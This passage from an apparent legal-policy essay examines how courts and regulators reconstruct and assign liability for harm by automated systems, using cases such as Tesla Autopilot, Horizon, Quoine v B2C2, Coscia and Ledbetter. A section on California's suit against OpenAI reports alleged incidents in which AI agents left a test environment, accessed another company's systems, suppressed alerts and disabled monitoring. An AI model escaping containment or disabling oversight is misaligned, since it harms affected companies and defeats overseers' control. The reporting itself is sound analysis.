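Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a way of connecting this kind of monitoring to the system's permission to operate. Their proposal is for robots in places such as warehouses and hospitals. Let *B* be the range of behaviour and conditions for which someone has certified the robot, and *S*(*t*) its observed state at time *t*. The monitor estimates the distance between them,

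Δ(*t*) = *d*(*S*(*t*), *B*),

which is zero while the robot stays inside the certified range. If the distance exceeds a set tolerance, somebody must respond.

The response depends on what has changed. If the robot's behaviour has changed, the operator narrows what it may do, tests it again and, if necessary, suspends it. If its surroundings have changed, such as when a warehouse becomes much more crowded, the robot needs a new certificate because the old one no longer describes its situation. As in the AULA proposal for AI agents, software can narrow the robot's permissions, but only people may widen them. Eide and Holt would respond to weak signals with minor measures, such as more frequent checks, which makes false alarms easier to tolerate.

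They also want each authorisation to state the longest permitted delay between detecting drift and responding to it. They write that a system that "detects drift but responds slowly" gives only nominal protection. In the hiring example, the gap means two fewer women are selected each month. Detecting it takes 32 months, and if managers then spend a year discussing the result, another 24 women miss out. Better statistics can shorten only the detection time, so the response time needs its own limit.

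Under a 90-day limit of this kind, Carney's ruling against Robodebt's method on 8 March 2017 would have required the department to appeal, change the method or suspend the demands by 6 June. The department kept basing debts on averaging alone for 29 months after that date. The Royal Commission proposed a similar rule for legal advice, requiring a department to finalise a draft within three months or record why it will not. For the law firm's draft of August 2018, that deadline would have fallen a year before the scheme stopped using averaging alone.

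Eide and Holt have not tested their design on a real or simulated robot, and say they have no data for setting thresholds. They also concede that the distance is not a single number anyone can measure directly. An operator would have to track several substitutes and decide how to combine them. The case for a response limit does not depend on solving this, because a deadline can follow any alarm, including one based on a simple count of lost appeals.

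A deadline that starts when someone detects a problem gives the operator a reason not to look for one. Eide and Holt partly address this by setting out how a suspended robot can return to work, since operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have more reason to hide problems. An overseer can also set test dates in advance and count the deadline from the day each result is due, whether or not anyone has calculated it.

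## Reconstructing what a fast system did for a court or regulator

A court or regulator judging a fast system has to work from the system's records, and the software may have changed several times since the act. The court or regulator must preserve the records, put the events in order, identify which version was running, attribute the act to a person or company, and then apply a legal test that lawmakers wrote mostly for human conduct. A gap at an early step affects the later ones. For instance, a programmer's reason for writing a line of code matters only if that line was running at the time.

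### Preserving the records

Many systems delete old records automatically, so someone has to switch the deletion off. In US federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it fails and the lost records can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. But the judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Forgetting to switch off automatic deletion would not normally justify that instruction.

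A single package of data became central to *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran past a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had reached down for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator.

Within minutes, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the package. The plaintiffs hired a specialist, who recovered the data from the car's computer and found signs that Tesla's server had received it. Tesla's lawyers accepted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

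The recovered data showed what the software had detected before the impact, which an ordinary event data recorder's readings would not have shown. This helped the plaintiffs argue that the car should have warned the driver. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, because pressing the accelerator overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and refused to order a new trial.

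Nobody can know what the jury would have decided without the data. But the plaintiffs got the data only because the chip had survived and they could pay someone to read it.

### Establishing the sequence

Investigators next combine the records into one timeline, which is only as precise as the clocks that timestamped the records. This can take far longer than the event itself. SEC and CFTC staff took 147 days to publish their main findings on the half-hour Flash Crash of May 2010. Police in London did not arrest Navinder Sarao until 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash.

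Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house. US authorities said he used a program that placed large sell orders close to the market price and kept moving them so that they were unlikely to trade. They said the program had up to $200 million of these orders in the market for more than two hours on the day of the crash. The 2010 findings did not mention him. A Chicago trader who had studied the day's orders later reported the pattern to the CFTC.

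Regulators and researchers disagree about how far Sarao caused the crash. The CFTC said in 2015 that he was significantly responsible for an imbalance between buy and sell orders that was one of the conditions that led to the crash. But the 2010 findings emphasised the mutual fund company's selling program, which had $4.1 billion of contracts to sell. Sarao had also placed similar orders on many other days without a crash, and he switched his program off at about 2.40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the day's trading and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

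The timing does not completely clear Sarao, because traders may have withdrawn while his orders were visible and stayed away afterwards. To measure his contribution, an investigator would have to estimate what other people's programs would have done without his orders, which a timeline cannot show. No court had to settle the question, because Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and spoofing is a crime whether or not it moves the market. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

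### Identifying the version and testing whether it worked

Investigators need the settings and the input data as well as the code, since changing one number in a settings file can alter what a program does. With all three, they can rerun a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input.

Many AI agents can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a shop's refund agent paid a false claim, and investigators give the same model the same conversation 1,000 times. If it pays in 30 of those runs, they learn that it makes this mistake about 3 per cent of the time. They still need the original log to find out what it did on the day. If the developer has withdrawn that version of the model, they cannot run the test.

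The log may also be wrong. The UK Post Office relied on records from Horizon, its branch accounting software, to accuse the people who ran its branches of theft and false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that used Horizon evidence. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

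The accusations were hard to answer because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed this requirement because it had become burdensome. A branch manager could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults.

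A system that is nearly always right can still produce many of the cases that reach court. Suppose accounting software serves 10,000 branches, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts also cause 12 shortfalls a year, half of the managers facing an unexplained loss are innocent, even though the software gets 99.99 per cent of monthly accounts right.

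In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. It did not want prosecutors to have to prove the reliability of every phone that had stored a text message or photograph. The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists had already proposed a middle course, in which the party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known faults, security failures and changes. The court would then decide whether it needed more proof. This would have been an improvement in the Horizon cases, but it depends on an honest and complete fault log.

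### Attributing the act

A program cannot be a defendant, so a court has to connect the program's actions to a person or company. That can be difficult when one company's software acts in another's name, as in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also supplied most of the buy and sell orders on it through its own program. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update that program, which stopped posting new orders to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin. By 19 April so few orders remained that the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price on offer.

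The trading firm B2C2 had a program that offered Ethereum at a preset price of 10 Bitcoin each when it found too few orders to work out a market price. The going rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin. The exchange operator, Quoine, cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine's software had placed the buy orders without contacting the two customers. The court still treated the contracts as the customers' own, because the exchange's terms described Quoine as merely providing a service. Jonathan Mance, the only judge to dissent, asked whether Quoine had any authority to sell Bitcoin that its customers did not own. The court did not decide this point because the parties had not argued it.

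It can also be unclear whether to blame the person who wrote a program or the one who used it. Someone who writes a program to order may not know how the customer plans to use it. US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a trading tool for Sarao. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its system did not cause the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable.

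### Whose state of mind counts

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about it and acted unconscionably. When B2C2's program sold the Ethereum, nobody at the firm knew the trades were happening.

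The trial judge looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The majority of the appeal court agreed that his knowledge mattered, but also counted what he learned up to the time the contract was made. Otherwise, a firm could discover that its customers were making a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and then argue that the programmer hadn't known of the mistake when he wrote the program.

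The majority asked whether the programmer, Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. Boonen had added the preset price so that the program could keep running without market data, and to protect B2C2 if a trade happened in those conditions. He first set a much higher price, then lowered it to 50 Bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that Boonen thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money.

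Boonen had also changed B2C2's code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's error. The trial judge accepted that he did this without knowing about the error. An investigator who had only the two change logs could easily have inferred a connection.

The majority ruled for B2C2. They also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

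Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought this showed what any reasonable trader would have concluded on seeing the prices. He proposed asking what such a trader would have thought if they had known the actual circumstances, whether or not a person was watching. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and did not think people who used them had accepted the results of every obvious malfunction.

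The majority thought that kind of test was artificial. The parties had agreed to trade without a person looking at each deal, and they could have agreed on a right to cancel. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make the warning part of the contract.

Mance persuasively criticises the majority's test. A programmer can nearly always imagine some unusual market in which a strange price would be genuine, so it will seldom be true that only a mistaken person could accept it. A programmer who thinks less about possible misuse may even be in a better position, though the words "should have known" limit this. Mance's own test has a practical difficulty because software may pass the gains on before anyone notices. B2C2's program had resold almost a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed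 the trades. Mance would have refused to cancel the trades if this harmed an innocent third party, but nobody had argued that it did.

The ruling concerns deterministic programs, which do only what someone programmed them to do. If a program learns its own pricing strategy, its programmer may never have considered the offer it makes. The extended period then matters more, because the court can ask what the firm learned from watching the program and why the firm left it running.

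### A program's design as evidence of intent

The design of a program can also show that its user meant to break the law. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) upheld a futures trader's conviction for spoofing and commodities fraud. A 2010 US statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors therefore had to prove Coscia's intent for each order, although his programs placed hundreds of thousands.

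When Coscia wanted to sell five copper contracts at a high price, his program offered them and then placed much larger orders to buy. The apparent demand pushed the price up, the five contracts sold, and the program cancelled the large orders. It then did the reverse to buy the contracts back more cheaply. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011 Coscia made $1.4 million this way.

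Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as someone accepted part of a large order or all of the small one. The small orders had no similar protection against being filled. When regulators asked Coscia why, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

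The trading records matched the design.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Share left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-speed traders' large orders |

Coscia argued that high-speed traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, so nothing distinguished his intent from theirs. The appeals court answered that lawful traders cancel in response to events after they place an order, whereas he never wanted his large orders to trade. A cancellation rule alone does not prove this, because an honest trader may also withdraw an order after a few milliseconds. The court relied on the combined effect of the three rules, Park's testimony and the difference between his large and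 small orders.

A program that learned to spoof by trial and error would have no designer like Park to testify and no instruction to build a decoy. Prosecutors might then have to show that its user saw the pattern and let it continue. Carelessness would not be enough under the US statute, which requires that the user intended to cancel the orders.

### A false statement that changed nothing

In another US case, the sequence of events was fairly clear, but the prosecution failed on the legal test. The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds on the Ethereum blockchain in April 2023. Chowdhary (2026) explains how in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available to whoever controls the order of transactions in a block.

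The brothers placed eight transactions as bait for trading bots that profit by trading just before and after someone else's order. The bots included their own trades in a proposed block, whose contents were supposed to stay hidden until the block was final. Software called a relay released the contents early, after receiving a signed summary with two important fields set to zero. The brothers then replaced the bots' planned trades with their own. Prosecutors called this fraud, and the defence called it a legitimate trading strategy.

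The trial lasted three weeks. The jury could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). On 16 November 2026 she acquitted both brothers of every charge and closed the case, so there will be no retrial.

Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing its recipient. Clarke found that the relay never checked the two false fields, which therefore "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also considered it relevant that the trades were not made on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. She did not rule that the conduct was right,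 or lawful under statutes the prosecutors had not used.

Investigators can often test this by running the receiving software with the false information and again with true information, to see whether it behaves differently. Coscia's orders would have made a difference, because other traders' programs reacted to them. The drawback is that, on this reasoning, fraud is harder to establish when a system checks nothing, even though such a system is easier to exploit. In such cases, prosecutors may do better with a law on unauthorised access, if the facts support it, than with one that depends on deception.

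All these cases took years, even when the act itself took seconds.

| Event | Length of the act | Time until a later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia's trading, 2011 | Two-thirds of a second per cycle, for ten weeks | About three years to the indictment and six to the appeal ruling |
| B2C2's trades, April 2017 | 13 trades in a day | 2 years and 10 months to the appeal ruling |
| Tesla crash, April 2019 | Seconds | 6 years and 3 months to the verdict |
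| Peraire-Bueno trades, April 2023 | 12 seconds | 13 months to the indictment and 3 years and 7 months to the acquittal |

An organisation that keeps its logs only for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted them before any of these stages. It therefore needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as an incident occurs, before anyone knows whether there will be a case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

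A regulator may know that something happened but lack the records to reconstruct it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says he is in this position with OpenAI. He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on his allegations.

California's suit against OpenAI follows an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports his allegation that OpenAI officials told his office the company had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times. According to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents.

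Bonta also says OpenAI obstructed his investigation by refusing to detail "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He alleges it answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Other states had already pressed the company for information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from Pennsylvania's attorney general, describes a coalition that saw the incident as a failure to test and release the technology responsibly.

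OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri described "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI also says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

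Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a detailed report on one incident and withhold the records of others. No one can judge from the 27 public cases how serious the others were, because OpenAI chose which to publish. Even full access to the records might leave gaps. Bonta points to OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened during an incident, investigators would need records from systems the agents could not reach, including those of the affected companies.

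The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. It does not have to prove what any of the 700 agents intended. The claims concern decisions people made over months, for which emails, test results and risk assessments may be better evidence than the agents' logs. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct.

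### Disclosure and presumptions of defect in the EU

A claimant usually loses if the evidence needed to prove the case is missing or nobody can understand it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, changes this for some claims. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

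Under Article 9, claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. Otherwise, a company in a software case could comply by handing over millions of lines of unexplained logs.

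Article 10 tells courts when to presume what the claimant would normally have to prove.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
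| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the product is so complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. If an automated car braked late and injured a cyclist, and the manufacturer refused to hand over the sensor data, the court would presume that the car was defective unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. In a US federal court, the cyclist could get a similar presumption about lost data only by proving that the manufacturer had meant to deprive others of it.

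The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company that never made a log has nothing to hand over. A recital to the directive partly closes this gap by treating a product without legally required logging functions as breaking a mandatory safety rule, which leads to a presumption that the product is defective. Until the AI Act's postponed logging duties apply, this presumption will help only where another law requires a log.

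The last presumption in the table is the most useful against an AI system whose workings nobody can explain. It is also the least predictable, because judges in 27 countries will have to decide what counts as "excessive difficulties". A claimant still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, such as similar failures in other cars with the same software.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they do not use for work. It would not have helped B2C2 or Quoine, and it does not cover someone whose only loss is money, such as a person whose benefits an agency has miscalculated.

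## Bringing a claim when the harm appeared years later

A claimant with good evidence can still lose by suing too late. Most legal claims have a limitation period, the time within which the claimant must start proceedings. When a system does harm slowly, that period may end before the claimant knows anything is wrong.

### Why the law sets time limits

One reason for time limits is that evidence deteriorates. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, partly dissenting in *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), quoted an older ruling about claims that aren't pursued until "evidence has been lost, memories have faded, and witnesses have disappeared". The other reason is that people need to be able to treat the past as settled. For example, a company can't hold money in reserve forever against claims it has never heard of.

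The two reasons for time limits, that evidence fades and that defendants should be able to treat old matters as settled, are weaker when software does the harm slowly. Unlike a witness's memory, a log is as accurate after ten years as when it was written, provided nobody has deleted it. Some evidence still fades, such as the developers' memory of why they chose a setting. A company that is still running the faulty system, and perhaps still profiting from it, has little reason to regard the matter as settled. Time limits also assume that the claimant could have sued earlier, which is untrue of someone who had no means of noticing the harm.

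### Four possible starting points

The length of a limitation period matters less than the event that starts it. Suppose hospital software sets a patient's daily dose of a drug slightly too high. In month 12 the drug starts to damage her kidneys, but she has no symptoms. She takes the last dose in month 24, and in month 30 a specialist traces the damage to the software. The table uses a three-year limit.

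| Time runs from | Starts | Ends | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act (the software sets the dose) | Month 0 | Month 36 | The period can end before the patient knows of the harm |
| The injury | Month 12 | Month 48 | Nobody can date silent damage exactly |
| The last of a series of acts (the final dose) | Month 24 | Month 60 | While the series continues, the period never starts |
| Discovery | Month 30 | Month 66 | The parties may dispute when she should have known |

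A suit she files in month 50 is too late if the limitation period starts at the act or the injury, but in time if it starts at the last dose or at discovery.

Courts must also decide how much of a series a claim can cover. O'Connor pointed out that in US competition law each new unlawful act starts a new period, but generally only for the harm that act caused. Under such a rule, a patient who sued in month 50 could recover only for doses since month 14. The rule works well for overcharges by pricing software, because each purchase has its own price, but badly for kidney damage, which no doctor could divide up by dose.

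### Separate acts and continuing wrongs

Abner Morgan, a Black electrician, complained in February 1995 that the railway company Amtrak had discriminated against him since hiring him in 1990. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a worker must file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) before suing. The deadline is 180 days after the unlawful practice "occurred", or 300 days in some states. Morgan had 300 days, a period that, counted back from his complaint, began in May 1994.

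All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that a dismissal, a refusal to hire or a denied promotion is a separate act with its own deadline. But a hostile work environment consists of repeated conduct, and a single insult may not be unlawful on its own, so five of them counted the whole environment as one unlawful practice. A worker who files in time after any contributing act can therefore recover for all of it.

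In the court's example, harassment lasts from day 1 to day 400 and the worker files on day 401. The claim covers the first 100 days too, although they are more than 300 days old. A long gap in the harassment makes no difference if the later act is part of the same environment, but an unrelated later act does not bring the earlier ones into the claim. To protect employers, the majority relied on laches, a defence against a claimant whose unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. O'Connor thought this too uncertain. She would have treated each day as a separate occurrence, so that nobody could wait ten years and then sue over all of them.

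The patient's overdose resembles a hostile environment, since one slightly excessive dose may do no harm and only the total injures her. But a defendant could argue that the software made a single decision in month 0 and that every later dose was only an effect of that decision.

### Ledbetter v. Goodyear

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the same question about pay in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co., Inc.* (2007). Lilly Ledbetter worked at Goodyear's tyre plant in Gadsden, Alabama, from 1979 to 1998, mostly as an area manager. Her salary started equal to the men's, but her raises, which depended on her supervisors' evaluations, were smaller. By the end of 1997 she earned $3,727 a month, while the 15 men in the same job earned between $4,286 and $5,236, or 15 to 40 per cent more.

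Small differences grow when each raise is a percentage of current salary. If one manager gets 3 per cent a year and another 4.5 per cent, their salaries differ by about 1.5 per cent after one year and nearly 16 per cent after ten.

Ledbetter went to the EEOC in March 1998, so her 180-day filing period covered only acts since 26 September 1997. A jury found that Goodyear had paid her less because of her sex. The appeals court overturned the verdict. It considered only Goodyear's decisions to deny her a raise in 1997 and 1998, and found too little evidence that either was discriminatory. Ledbetter did not contest that finding in the Supreme Court. She argued that every paycheck within the 180 days was itself unlawful, because earlier discrimination had made it smaller.

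Five of the nine justices rejected this argument on 29 May 2007. Samuel Alito wrote for them that setting someone's pay is a separate act, like a dismissal, and that the time limit for filing runs from when the employer makes the decision and communicates it. Ledbetter's claim also required proof of intent, and she did not allege that anyone had meant to discriminate when issuing the later paychecks. Alito wrote that "current effects alone cannot breathe life into prior, uncharged discrimination". He added that evidence of intent may fade quickly, whereas raises are usually documented. The supervisor whom Ledbetter mainly blamed had died before the trial.

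The majority accepted that every paycheck is a new violation if the pay structure itself discriminates. On this reasoning, an employer whose software was designed to pay women less would break the law every payday. But an employer whose software added 3 per cent to everyone's salary would commit no new violation, even if past bias had lowered some of those salaries. Many automated systems similarly use past human decisions as input.

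Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting for four justices, wrote that pay gaps develop in small steps and that employers often hide them. Goodyear kept salaries confidential, and a woman who gets a raise may not suspect that her colleagues got larger ones. Ginsburg argued that the ruling would make many workers "sue too soon to prevail", then shut them out once the gap was large enough to prove. She thought unequal pay was closer to a hostile work environment than to a dismissal, and noted that an employer saves money every time it pays the lower wage.

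The dissent has the better argument where the harm is gradual. The supervisor's death did make Goodyear's defense harder, because his motive was at issue. But the reasons for a program's output lie largely in its code, settings and input data, which a company can keep for decades.

Congress reversed the rule with the *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009*. A violation now occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory pay decision, when someone becomes subject to it, and each time the employer pays wages that result from it "in whole or in part". Employees can recover back pay for no more than two years before they file a charge. Congress backdated the Act to 28 May 2007, the day before the ruling.

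The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act does not start the filing period when a worker discovers the discrimination, so it may not help someone who learns of it a year after her final paycheck. In both *Morgan* and *Ledbetter*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a discovery rule could apply under Title VII. The Act also covers only pay, so each rejection by hiring software still has its own filing deadline. An applicant has 180 or 300 days to complain, but a gap between men's and women's selection rates may take 32 months to detect.

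### Time limits for defective products in the EU

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), combines a discovery rule with an outer limit. Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that is liable. They lose the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, whether or not they knew. The outer limit is 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for the person to sue within ten years.

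Suppose the dosing software went on the market five years before it set the patient's dose. The ten-year limit ends in month 60, so she has to sue by then rather than by month 66. The 25-year limit does not help her, because she knew enough to sue in month 30. If the damage had stayed hidden until month 70, she would probably have had three years from that point. The longer limit applies only to personal injury, so if a faulty program silently corrupted a family's photographs, the family would lose its claim after ten years.

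A substantial modification restarts the ten years. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the change must satisfy two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

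A routine security update would not normally start a new outer limit, but an unforeseen update probably would if it extended the dosing software to patients with weak kidneys and made overdoses more likely. If the manufacturer released that update two years before the software set the patient's dose, the new outer limit would end in month 96, and the three-year period would again decide her deadline.

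This leaves a gap for smaller updates. Manufacturers are liable for defects caused by updates under their control, but only a substantial update restarts the ten years. If a faulty smaller update arrives in year nine, an injured user may have only a year to sue. Where the two conditions apply, manufacturers also have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first risk assessment, since a change they foresaw does not restart the period.

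### Which states are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December, because a correction in May 2026 brought the date forward by a day. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

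Germany has since caught up. The Bundestag was due to vote on modernising product liability law on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week reported that it had passed the law (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria looks certain to be late, since its government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Other states may have acted since the summer.

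An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a state that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the patient would have to start from the existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. That law already has the three-year and ten-year limits from the EU's 1985 directive, but not the 25-year limit for injuries that are slow to appear.

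### Five years with a claim but no log

Now suppose the hospital deletes its logs after six months, the minimum under the EU AI Act, and the ten-year limit is still far off. If a person learns of the harm in month *d*, the limitation period lasts *L* months and the operator keeps logs for *R* months, the time between deleting the log and the last day to sue is

*d* + *L* − *R* = 30 + 36 − 6 = 60 months.

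The software's log of the patient's treatment is lost two years before she learns that she needs it. Her medical file still shows the dose, which would have been right for someone weighing 86 kilograms, but she weighed 68. A nurse may have swapped the digits when typing her weight, or the software may have miscalculated from the correct weight. The log would have shown which weight the software received, and so whether the hospital or the product was at fault.

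A duty to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is likely would not have saved the log, because in month 6 nobody expected a lawsuit. If the manufacturer never had the log, the patient also cannot rely on the directive's presumption against a defendant that fails to disclose evidence. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove would still require some evidence of a defect, such as similar overdoses in other patients.

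### What could close the gap

Lawmakers could require operators to keep more, or change who loses when a record is missing.

| Remedy | What the patient would gain | Cost objection | Privacy objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every log until claims expire | The weight the software received | Storage, and keeping old software versions in working order | Everyone's health data stays at risk for the sake of a few claims |
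| Keep a random sample of logs | Evidence of how often the software erred | Someone has to draw and check the sample | The sampled patients carry the risk for everyone else |
| Keep a short summary of each decision | The weight, the dose and the software version | The designer has to predict which facts will matter | The summary must remain traceable to her |
| Presume against the party without the record | A defendant who has to disprove the claim | Careful firms may pay for harm they did not cause | Firms may keep everything to protect themselves |

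Keeping every log gives courts the most evidence, but most of it would probably never be used. If a hospital treats 10,000 new patients a year and keeps their logs for 25 years, it will hold data on 250,000 people. If one in 1,000 sues, only 250 people's records will be relevant to a lawsuit. EU data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so the hospital would have to justify holding the rest.

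A 1 per cent sample of decisions has a 99 per cent chance of missing any particular one, but it can still support a claimant's case indirectly. If the software miscalculates one dose in 20, a sample of 100 decisions should contain about five errors, which would help to show that a defect was likely.

The summary is the most practical record to keep for this kind of dispute. It needs only one line of text per decision, and the hospital could store names separately and have staff reconnect them only when a patient or a court asked. It fails if the dispute depends on something the designer left out, such as a blood test result.

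A presumption is fairest when the law already required the party to keep the missing record. If the hospital could lawfully delete its log after six months, penalising it for the deletion would change the rule retroactively. A legislature could instead require operators to keep the short summary for as long as a claim is possible, and have courts presume against any operator that cannot produce it. The presumption should apply to whoever controlled the record. If it applied to manufacturers when hospitals deleted logs, manufacturers would probably demand their own copies, and each patient's data would be stored in two places.

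## Using a judgment about the past to change what the system does next

If the patient who received the overdose wins her case, the damages compensate her, but the software may go on miscalculating other patients' doses. That depends on how the ruling affects the people who run the software and whether they still use the same version.

### How a ruling affects future conduct

Damages can deter harm, because a hospital that expects to pay for overdoses has a financial reason to prevent them. A ruling can also set a precedent, since courts in common law countries must follow a higher court's reasoning in similar cases. The ruling therefore matters even to firms that nobody has sued, but only if their systems are similar. The Singapore court's ruling on B2C2 concerned a deterministic program, so a firm whose software learns to set its own prices can argue that the ruling does not apply.

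A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a party to do something or stop doing it. A party that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. Boone reported that California wants court-ordered changes at OpenAI. In a supervised settlement, the defendant agrees to change its conduct and an outsider checks that it does. The US Department of Justice's proposed settlement with RealPage provides for a court-appointed monitor.

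In a recall, a manufacturer corrects every product with the same defect, including those that have not yet harmed anyone. For software, this may only require sending an update.

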